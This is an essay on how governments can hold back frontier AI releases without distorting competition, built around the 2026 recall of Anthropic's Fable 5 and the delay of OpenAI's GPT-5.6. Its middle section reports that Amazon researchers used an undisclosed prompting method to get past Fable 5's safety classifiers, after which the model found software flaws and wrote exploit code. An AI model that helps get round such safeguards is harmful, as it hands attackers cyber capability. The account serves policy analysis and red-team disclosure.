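# How governments can gate frontier AI models without distorting competition between labs

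## What is a government gate, and when does it distort competition?

A government gate is any power, formal or informal, by which a government decides whether, when or to whom a company may release an AI model. Other industries have had gates for decades. An American drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and a mobile operator cannot transmit until a regulator assigns it frequencies. AI gates are recent and mostly informal. They became commercially important in June and July 2026, when the United States held back new models from Anthropic and then from OpenAI, which sell close substitutes to many of the same customers.

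People who favour such gates usually cite safety. A model that can find and exploit software flaws may help criminals from the day it is released, and withdrawing it later does not undo the damage. Someone who accepts this argument can still worry about how a gate works in detail, because an official who holds a model for review also decides, intentionally or not, how long rivals can sell their models without competition from it.

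### What a gate holds back

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is about as capable as the best existing models, or more capable. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, answer questions, draft documents and operate other programs. The companies that build frontier models, usually called labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

A lab spends heavily on chips, electricity and researchers before it makes a model's first sale. It earns the money back through monthly subscriptions to a chat assistant, contracts with businesses and governments, and metered access, where a customer's software sends requests to the model and the customer pays by the amount of text processed. Many metered customers write their software so that it can send the same request to any of several labs' models, which lets them change supplier in a day. Subscribers and firms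 with signed contracts switch more slowly.

Leads in this market are short, so a delay that a pharmaceutical company would barely notice can matter a good deal to a lab. Each of the big labs releases several models a year, and the top-ranked model commonly loses its place within weeks or a few months. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab can expect its new model to be the best on sale for 90 days. A 30-day hold on this lab alone could use up a third of that period. For a drug with ten years of protected sales, the same hold would use up less than one per cent.

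### The forms a gate can take

The most familiar government gate is a licence that a developer must obtain before releasing a product. The developer earns nothing from the product while it waits. The reviewer has little reason to hurry, because the public blames an agency for approving a harmful product but hardly notices the sales and benefits lost to a slow decision. No federal statute in the United States requires such a licence for AI models, though bills in Congress would make some testing mandatory.

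A voluntary test often works like a mandatory one in practice. The developer is legally free to release its model without waiting, but it waits because it wants government contracts or fears that refusing would bring on something harsher. This arrangement disadvantages the labs that cooperate. A lab that skips the test gains a head start, meaning the time during which one firm sells a new product while a rival's comparable product is not yet allowed or, in this case, while its maker is voluntarily holding it back.

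A government can also allow a release but restrict who may buy the model, for example by barring foreign customers under export rules or limiting use to a list of approved organisations. A lab then loses only some of its sales, but the loss can be uneven across labs, since a ban on foreign sales hurts a lab with many foreign customers far more than one that sells mostly at home.

The government can also recall a model, which means making a lab withdraw it after it has gone on sale. A hold before release loses a lab potential customers, while a recall takes away a service that existing customers have built into their own products. Those customers have to find a replacement, most obviously from a rival, and some will not come back. Recalls also work only on models that the developer runs on its own or its partners' computers. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download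 its trained parameters and run it, so a government that relies on recalls has a power over some competitors that it lacks over others.

### Executive Order 14409

The main American instrument is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned that a similar policy could weaken the country's technological lead. According to press accounts cited in Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, earlier drafts gave the government 90 days with each model, and shortening this to 30 days did much to reduce industry scepticism.

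The order's third section, as printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives several agencies 60 days to build two things. One is a classified benchmarking process, a secret set of tests of how well an AI model can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence and code-breaking agency, consults other officials and then decides whether a model's results pass the threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model". The text gives no number for the threshold and no public definition of the label, a gap that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) flagged for legislators.

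The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so under this order a model that was unusually helpful to someone making a pathogen but mediocre at hacking would not count as covered. Skill at writing software overlaps with skill at breaking it, so a lab that makes its money from programming tools is likely to cross the threshold sooner than one whose models are best at something else, such as conversation.

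The agencies' other task is a voluntary framework, designed together with AI developers. It has three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation.
- A developer can let the government examine a covered model, for 30 days at most, before the model goes to any other "trusted partners".
- Developers and officials together choose those trusted partners, the organisations that may use the model before its general release.

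The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, although much of the press described them as a wait before public release. The order contains no rule on how long the partner stage lasts or what ends it. Just Security's commentary emphasizes that a model could therefore, in principle, stay with the government and a circle of partners indefinitely, and I think that is a fair reading of the wording. The 30 days are also a cap on access, not a deadline for a review decision, because the order doesn't require any official to approve or refuse anything when they end.

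Section 3(c) of Trump's order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) treats this as the end, for now, of a proposal then circulating in Washington for an "FDA for AI". It also points out that the order creates what a mandatory regime would need first, a government test that can measure when a model has become dangerous. The disclaimer covers only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws. The disclaimer did not prevent the administration from requiring Anthropic, later that month, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

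Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that developers consider building up to 30 days of government access into their release schedules, even though the test is voluntary. The title of Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) includes the phrase "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications." Neither law firm's note shows that any lab waited, but both fit the pattern of a voluntary test that comes to determine release dates.

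Under Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A lab that waits 30 days while its rival waits five would need to rely on some other law to sue. The White House finalised the framework in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

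### Testing agreements and the September accord

Government testing of unreleased models predates the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements provide for testing before and after release, in classified settings where necessary. Developers "frequently" hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model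 can do.

The centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. In November, an Associated Press story published by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

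On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord sets out four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models (Mascellino, 2026). They are to run internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks; have an internal team check those controls; bring in an outside auditor; and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord is under 400 words long and has no stated mechanism for holding a firm liable, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", while Musk said the executives had agreed to "grading each other's homework".

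The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the auditor's job is "to monitor model safety".

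The accord is not a gate, because it gives no official the power to delay a release. It still bears on competition, because rivals shaped it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the text and circulated the draft, according to reporting collected in The Next Web's *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026), and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Membership is also uneven. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but do not appear among the five companies in CAISI's announcements. Two labs with similar models may face different expectations because of what each has signed.

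### Competitive neutrality

A gate is competitively neutral if equally risky models get the same decision on the same schedule, whoever made them. This definition covers how the government treats models, not how customers are divided among labs.

A little arithmetic helps. Say lab A finishes a model on day *a* and lab B finishes a comparable one on day *b*, and that the government holds them for *h*(A) and *h*(B) days. A's head start over B is then

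(*b* − *a*) + (*h*(B) − *h*(A)).

The first bracket is the lead A earned by finishing earlier, and the second comes from the gate. If A finishes on day 0 and B on day 20, and each waits 30 days, A keeps its 20-day lead. If A instead waits 45 days and B waits 10, A reaches the market on day 45 and B on day 30, so B goes on sale 15 days before A despite finishing 20 days after it.

Whether that reversal is a distortion depends on why the holds differed. There are four possible reasons, and they often occur together.

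**A's model may be riskier.** For example, it may be able to break into systems that B's model cannot, and need safeguards that take a month to build. A should lose sales in this case, because the loss comes from a property of the model that A can change, and it gives every lab a reason to fix such problems before submitting a model.

**A may have waited longer in a queue.** If reviewers can examine only one model at a time and B submitted its model the day before A did, A's extra wait reflects the size of the testing staff and gives customers no information about either model. A first-come, first-served queue turns a one-day difference in submission into a delay as long as a whole review, even though it may look fair.

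**The government may have judged the two on different evidence.** CAISI's testing practice shows how easily this can happen. If testers received A's model with its safeguards removed and B's with them switched on, A's would look more dangerous even if the two were identical. A single benchmark for everyone should reduce this problem, which is a point in favour of the order's design. But the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, as independent assessors, but acknowledges that this would add time and cost, both of which matter in this market.

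**Or the government may have favoured B.** Just Security's commentary argues that the order invites this. Leading firms help write the framework and choose the partners, and the order sets no criteria for either, so firms with access to the White House can entrench themselves while smaller ones struggle to catch up. The commentary describes opportunity and incentive but does not show that officials favoured anyone, and it acknowledges that the order may have no effect.

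The last three are distortions because the lab loses customers for reasons unrelated to its model's danger. They also weaken the safety argument for the gate, because a lab that expects its wait to depend on luck or connections has less to gain from making its model safer and more to gain from submitting early or hiring lobbyists.

Aiming for a gate that never shifts market share would be a mistake, though. Such a gate would have to hold dangerous and harmless models for the same time, or hold them so briefly that no customer noticed, and either way its findings would have no consequences. A uniform waiting period can still do some good without judging any model, for instance by giving defenders time to patch their software. And a gate that works well may rarely hold a model, because labs fix problems beforehand. Even then it shifts sales, because a lab that spends three more weeks on safeguards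 releases its model three weeks later.

Equal holds also affect labs differently. While A and B both wait, a third lab whose older model is already the best on sale keeps selling it. Neutrality as used here does not correct for that, and a government that tried to would have to manage market shares directly.

The four causes can look the same from outside. If one model is held for 45 days and another for 10, any of the causes, or a mixture of them, could explain the difference. For example, 20 of the extra 35 days might have gone to real safety problems and 15 to the queue, in which case only the 15 are a distortion. Separating the causes would require the submission dates, the tests the reviewers ran, the version of each model they tested, and the threshold they applied. Under Executive Order 14409, the tests and the threshold are classified.

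## What happened when Washington held back two labs' models in 2026?

Both holds grew out of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and chose not to sell to the public. It could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks without human help. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave the model to 12 American technology and finance companies so they could repair their systems before hackers found the flaws. It then gave the model to about 40 more American software firms.

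The programme's growth weakened Anthropic's standing with security officials. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that the administration approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab had quickly cut off a telecoms company when officials asked. Before Anthropic's next release, the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls, which require government permission to supply a technology to foreigners.

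### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to Glasswing partners.

A source close to Anthropic told Axios, for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and that nobody had objected. Other sources in Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said officials had described the launch to Anthropic as the first test case for Executive Order 14409. But the order was one week old, and the agencies had not yet written the testing framework it called for, so nobody had defined what passing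 the test meant.

Researchers at Amazon then found a prompting method that got past Fable 5's classifiers. The model identified flaws in software and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon reported this to Anthropic. Amazon's position was unusual because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, sold Anthropic's models to its cloud customers and built competing models.

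The finding reached the government on Thursday, June 11. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day, adding that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every lab's frontier models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported without naming them. It is unclear who started these discussions. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

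Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. By the company's account, it received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government approval before any foreign national, including some of Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic risked civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. It had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

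The order therefore took the models away from Americans too, although on paper it covered only foreigners. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used export law to get the full withdrawal they had failed to negotiate. The sequence of calls fits that reading, since officials had asked for a complete withdrawal before they sent the letter.

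Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, but no foreign ones. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the European Union had lost access within days of Anthropic offering it in early June. Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

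### The delay of GPT-5.6

Meanwhile, OpenAI had a new model, GPT-5.6, nearly ready. According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the company had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic shut its models off, and had let the White House preview what the model could do. On June 24 Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to make sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked OpenAI to release it first to a small set of government-approved partners. The source said they did so because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

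OpenAI complied and opened GPT-5.6 as a limited preview on June 26. Altman wrote publicly that the company had planned an open launch for that day. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step that should not become the "long-term default". Anthropic announced the partial return of Mythos 5 a few hours later, so for the next few days both labs' strongest new models were available only to customers the government had accepted. O'Brien (2026) reported both announcements for the Associated Press in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

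The preview covered the flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* notes that Terra and Luna did not advance the frontier. Officials had voiced no public concern about these two models, yet their release was delayed as long as Sol's. OpenAI's announcement does not make clear whether officials asked for this or the company preferred to launch all three together.

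CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the models while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release (*Scoop*, 2026), and OpenAI released all three models to the public on July 9.

Without any holds, Anthropic would have had 17 days alone on the market, from Fable 5's launch on June 9 to GPT-5.6's planned release on June 26. Fable 5 was off sale for 19 days and GPT-5.6 was delayed by 13, so the head-start formula gives 17 + (13 − 19) = 11 days, a loss of six. Anthropic had three of those 11 days before the recall and eight after it. The formula gives equal weight to a day of recall and a day of delay, but the recall was probably more harmful because Fable 5 already had customers.

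### How the two holds differed

| | Anthropic (Fable 5, Mythos 5) | OpenAI (GPT-5.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Recall, three days after launch | Delay before general release |
| Instrument | Export control directive, with penalties | Request from two White House offices |
| Who raised the alarm | Amazon and at least five other companies | Officials, after OpenAI showed them the model |
| Evidence | Amazon's report of a safeguard bypass | OpenAI's preview, then CAISI's tests |
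| Notice | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account | At least two weeks of discussions |
| Length | 19 days for Fable 5; 14 for Mythos 5 at some American organisations, longer elsewhere | 13 days |
| Access during the hold | None until June 26, then selected American organisations (Mythos 5 only) | A small group of partners |
| Concessions | A stricter classifier and four public commitments | "Many changes", not described |

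Anthropic described its concessions in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company says it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic promised earlier government access to models and their safeguards, faster sharing of information about bypasses, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry standard. According to the Center for AI Safety, Lutnick's letter lifting the controls also recorded an agreement to collaborate on future releases and to notify the government of malicious activity.

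Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, including Lutnick and Bessent, but did not say what they were. Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*, also quotes him as welcoming government testing if it is "understandable, fair and quick". The other lab listed its concessions, but without OpenAI's list, outsiders cannot check whether officials asked both for the same standard of protection.

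### Two accounts of June 12

The administration attributed the controls to Anthropic's conduct as much as to its technology. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem led to the controls. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused officials' request to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that the government then acted reluctantly. Other officials described the controls to Politico as a last resort. By the administration's account, Anthropic had told the world that its technology was dangerous but showed little concern when a trusted partner got past its defences.

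Anthropic disputes both this account of events and the danger. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained no details to act on. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), written that night, says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic later repeated the work in Amazon's report using other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, found the same flaws, and every model it tested reproduced the one demonstration of an exploit. The company argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

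The administration and Anthropic disagree about what the bypass gave access to. Fox Business, relaying the administration's concerns, wrote that it opened the full cyber abilities of Mythos. Anthropic says it reached only routine defensive work, which the classifiers had been blocking as a precaution. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic also says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

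Anthropic has the stronger argument on the specific findings, because it named the models that matched Fable 5 and the government has published no reply. But Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and is also the source for CAISI's opinion. The comparisons also can't show what a determined attacker might have got out of Fable 5 by taking the same approach further. An official could reasonably worry more about a small weakness in the most capable model than about the same weakness in a less capable one.

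One official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own security apparatus was "hardened", which might take a few weeks. That reason had little to do with Amazon's report. If it was the real reason, Anthropic could not have ended the hold early by fixing the model. The hold would have given defenders time to prepare, and a neutral gate would have imposed the same wait on every model of similar ability.

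Critics suspected retaliation. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over contract terms, and Sacks had attacked the company for months. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the administration, said he could not tell whether the move was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", in a post that Nolan quotes. Sacks denied any connection to the Pentagon dispute.

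### Is this licensing in practice?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. It argues that after the administration forced Anthropic's models off the market, other labs had reason to wait for approval. Two weeks later OpenAI, under no order, limited its launch because officials asked, and it opened the model to everyone only after they were satisfied. The remaining labs can see what happened to Anthropic and will wait too. In the paper's view, the government therefore decides when a model may go on sale and who may use it first, as a licensing authority would, even though Congress never created one. An unnamed source made the same point to Axios on June 13, before OpenAI limited its launch, calling the Anthropic order a "de-facto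 licensing regime".

The White House rejects this description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios in July. In this view, companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official noted that the order disclaims mandatory licensing and said all testing and meetings were voluntary.

The denial is narrowly correct about OpenAI, since no law obliged the company to wait. It doesn't fit Anthropic, because the June 12 letter made government approval a legal condition of the company serving foreign customers. Lutnick himself wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". In June, an administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration.

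A lab's position under a voluntary arrangement depends on what happens when it refuses. In the only example so far, Anthropic declined for several hours to withdraw Fable 5, and an order with criminal penalties followed the same day. That case involved a model already on sale and a company that officials distrusted, so it does not prove that the government would have compelled OpenAI to comply, but OpenAI had good reason not to risk it. "Licensing in practice" seems a fair description of June and early July, although a real licensing system would have had a published standard, an application form and a deadline for a decision.

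Some of the critics supported government review. Transformer's commentary says truly dangerous models probably need oversight, but objects to an arbitrary decision made after release. Anthropic wrote on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. Sacks had defended the order against Anthropic, but after the request to OpenAI he warned that restricting access to America's best models put Trump's strategy for the AI race at risk, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*.

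### Which causes explain the unequal treatment?

Labs can face different waits because of risk, a queue, uneven evidence or favouritism, and risk explains part of the difference here. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the older Mythos Preview and found it competitive on one test of exploiting software while producing about a third as much text. Sol did not build a complete attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers by itself, and OpenAI rated it below the "critical" level of its own risk scale. A somewhat longer hold on Mythos 5 would be defensible on these facts. The hold on Fable 5 is harder to justify, because it was the version with strong safeguards and because older models that could match the reported behaviour stayed on sale throughout.

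An official told Axios that other models on the market did not reach Mythos's level. Axios reported later in June that two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If those evaluations are right, Washington held back two American labs' models but not foreign models of similar ability.

Nobody has reported that either lab had to wait for testers to finish with the other, although testing capacity was thin. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that CAISI had $15 million a year but needed $84 million to do its assigned work. Going first may have hurt Anthropic, because its staff had to negotiate over safeguards with no agreed procedure, whereas officials had settled the Mythos 5 terms by the day OpenAI began its preview. Altman expected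 OpenAI's next release to go "much smoother" for the same reason.

Of the four differences, the one in evidence is the best documented. The government recalled Fable 5 over a report by another company, although Anthropic says officials had helped test the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. It judged GPT-5.6 on a preview by the developer, followed by tests at CAISI. Nothing public indicates officials tried Amazon's technique on GPT-5.6. They also had no agreed measure of how serious a bypass is, and one source told Axios that having one might have prevented the export controls.

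Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could learn the technique. Given Anthropic's comparisons, Amazon's finding would presumably score low on added ability, but Anthropic is not a neutral author of the scale because its own product was recalled.

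Relying on other companies' reports creates a competitive problem even if every report is honest. A rival that finds a flaw in a new model can tell the developer, the government, or both. In June, reports to the government led to a model's removal from the market within about a day. Amazon had a large stake in Anthropic's success, so sabotage is an unlikely motive. The other five or more callers remain unnamed, so outsiders cannot tell how many sold competing models. Jassy had raised concerns about all labs' models, but the government acted against only one that week.

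There is circumstantial evidence of favouritism, but it is incomplete. Officials disliked Anthropic, gave it 90 minutes and recalled its product, while they gave OpenAI weeks of conversation. But they also held back OpenAI's model, and Fable 5 was back on general sale eight days before GPT-5.6 arrived. A government trying to cripple Anthropic would be unlikely to lift the controls after 18 days in return for a better classifier and some promises. The dispute over the Glasswing list also gave officials a non-political reason for distrust. Hostility probably made them less patient on June 12, but it is hard to conclude more than that from the public record.

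### Releases after July

The two big autumn launches for which some detail is available both began with restricted access, but neither is known to have involved a government order or request to delay.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company had itself slowed the release to add safety tests, and it kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI (2026) describes Astra as its first model to reach the critical level of cyber capability on its risk scale. Astra was still due to reach the public within days, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not reached that level, had waited 13 days. OpenAI's earlier tests and the limits on cyber use may explain the difference.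 The lab and the government may also have become quicker at the process, as Altman predicted.

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28 and gave it only to selected cybersecurity defenders. It promised a broad release "as soon as possible" once it had gathered feedback and improved its safeguards (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Carbon first in the world at the time, so most customers could not buy the top-ranked model. Google was also taking part in the government's voluntary testing before release, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon*, a summary of the company's announcement by the software directory TrustList. Google released the model generally on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), 13 days after the limited launch, the same interval as for GPT-5.6.

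The match may be a coincidence. Google's stated reasons are ordinary engineering ones, and labs had released models to trusted defenders first before any official asked them to, as Anthropic did in April. But a lab that expects the government to want a staged release can plan one itself, and then there is no request to report. Publishing the framework would help to tell these cases apart, but the White House had still not done so by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the things nobody outside could establish.

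## How much market share does a delay move?

A lab loses sales during a hold and can keep losing them afterwards. The amount depends mostly on how many of the held model's buyers go to a different lab and how long they stay there, both of which are hard to observe.

### From a hold to lost sales

Buyers of metered access tend to choose the most capable model they can get at an acceptable price. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured this on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to nearly every lab's models through one connection. They estimate that a model one standard deviation more capable than an otherwise similar one gets about fifteen times its share of traffic.

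When a hold removes the best model, its buyers fall back on the next best. If that is an older model from the same lab, the lab loses only the difference between what the two models earn, but if it is a rival's model, the lab loses the whole sale. Some buyers who switch to a rival then test its model on their own work, rewrite their instructions to suit it and connect it to their tools. They would have to repeat this work to switch back when the held model returns, so some stay with the rival. Economists have found similar lasting advantages for early entrants in medicines and mobile phone service.

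The loss therefore has two parts:

loss = (daily spend × share gap × days held) + (daily spend × share gap × fraction who stay × days they stay)

Daily spend is the total buyers pay all labs in a day. The share gap is the lab's share of daily spend with the model on sale, minus its share during the hold.

Suppose buyers in a hypothetical market spend $100m a day, and a lab's new model would add six points to its market share. A 19-day hold costs the lab $100m × 0.06 × 19 = $114m directly. If a quarter of the buyers who went elsewhere stay there for 180 days, the lab loses another $100m × 0.06 × 0.25 × 180 = $270m, more than twice the direct loss. This second figure is less certain because it depends on how long those buyers stay away. If they return after 60 days, it falls to $90m.

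The formula makes two simplifications that matter for short holds. It treats the fraction who stay as fixed, although almost nobody would integrate a replacement during a one-day hold. It also assumes that the full gap opens on the first day, which fits a recall better than a delay. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenRouter's buyers take about five and a half weeks to get halfway to a new choice. Without the delay, the model would have gained customers slowly in its first weeks, so part of its loss comes after release, while it is still catching up with where it would have been.

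If the government holds two labs' new models for the same 19 days, neither lab gains on the other. Each model would have taken four points of market share from the other lab, and these transfers cancel. But each would also have taken two points from suppliers that the gate doesn't cover, such as foreign labs and makers of open-weight models. Those suppliers keep a total of four points, worth $76m over the hold. If a quarter of the buyers stay with them for 180 days, they keep another $180m, which brings the total to $256m.

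The speed at which models lose market share gives another way to estimate the effect of a delay. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves in about twelve weeks, and that newer models from rival labs take roughly four fifths of what it loses. In their regression, the share falls by about 7 per cent a week. If rivals keep to their own release dates, a model that arrives 19 days late should start with about 17 per cent less share than it would have had, and one that arrives 13 days late with about 12 per cent less. In programming, where shares fall faster, a 19-day delay should reduce the starting share by about 20 per cent. They found no decline in translation over the first year, so a short hold might have very little effect on the share of a model sold mainly to translators.

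### Usage data from June 2026

Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a gateway that routes customers' requests to many labs' models. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) estimates spending on the gateway from each lab's list prices. Anthropic's share of that spending fell from 65 per cent in May to 61 per cent in June, while OpenAI's rose from 13.3 to 16.1 per cent. OpenAI's share of tokens, the units of text labs use to measure usage, fell from 12.5 to 10.3 per cent over the same month, so its average price per token rose relative to the gateway's average.

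*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a commentary on the Fable 5 hold, uses OpenRouter's daily figures to measure each lab's share of the tokens customers sent to models. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 per cent in the week of June 9 to 17.6 per cent in the week of June 23. Over the same two weeks, the share of GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese lab Z.ai, went from 0 to 6.7 per cent. GLM's starting share can't have been exactly zero, because the commentary also includes a figure of about 63 billion tokens a day for an older model, GLM-5.1, in early June. That is more than 1 per cent of the total, so GLM's gain was probably nearer five points.

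Token share is a poor guide to revenue because it counts cheap and expensive tokens equally. On Vercel's gateway, open-weight labs processed 29 per cent of June's tokens but received under 4 per cent of the spending. A lab could therefore lose several points of token share on OpenRouter while losing hardly any revenue.

### Why these figures do not isolate the hold

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, four days after Anthropic switched off Fable 5, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. Its daily volume on Vercel's gateway grew about fiftyfold by the end of June, but its low price would have won it customers whenever it launched.

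The daily figures help separate the effect of the recall from that of the launch. If the recall had been pushing customers towards GLM, the older GLM-5.1 should have gained traffic immediately. On June 13, 14 and 15 it processed between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day, less than its average earlier in the month. Its traffic jumped to 231 billion tokens on June 16, the day Z.ai announced the new model. The timing suggests that the launch was the main cause, though the evidence is weak because two of the three low-traffic days fell on a weekend.

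The size of the loss also depends on where each comparison starts. The government recalled Fable 5 three days after it went on sale, and the model did not exist in May, so losing it can't by itself have pushed Anthropic below its May share on Vercel's gateway. That would happen only if the recall also drove away users of Anthropic's other models, or if rivals gained for other reasons. Anthropic's June share was the same as April's, so May may have been an unusually good month. On OpenRouter, Anthropic had 19.1 per cent of tokens in the week before the launch. Its share fell 1.5 points from that level, half the drop from its launch-week peak.

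Both services also attract customers who switch easily. Zhang and colleagues describe OpenRouter's buyers as the segment most sensitive to price and capability, and note that this segment doesn't include large firms with negotiated contracts or users of the labs' own consumer apps. Vercel's customers can change models by editing one line. A hold therefore probably moves a larger share of spending on these services than in the rest of the market, and that spending probably returns more quickly.

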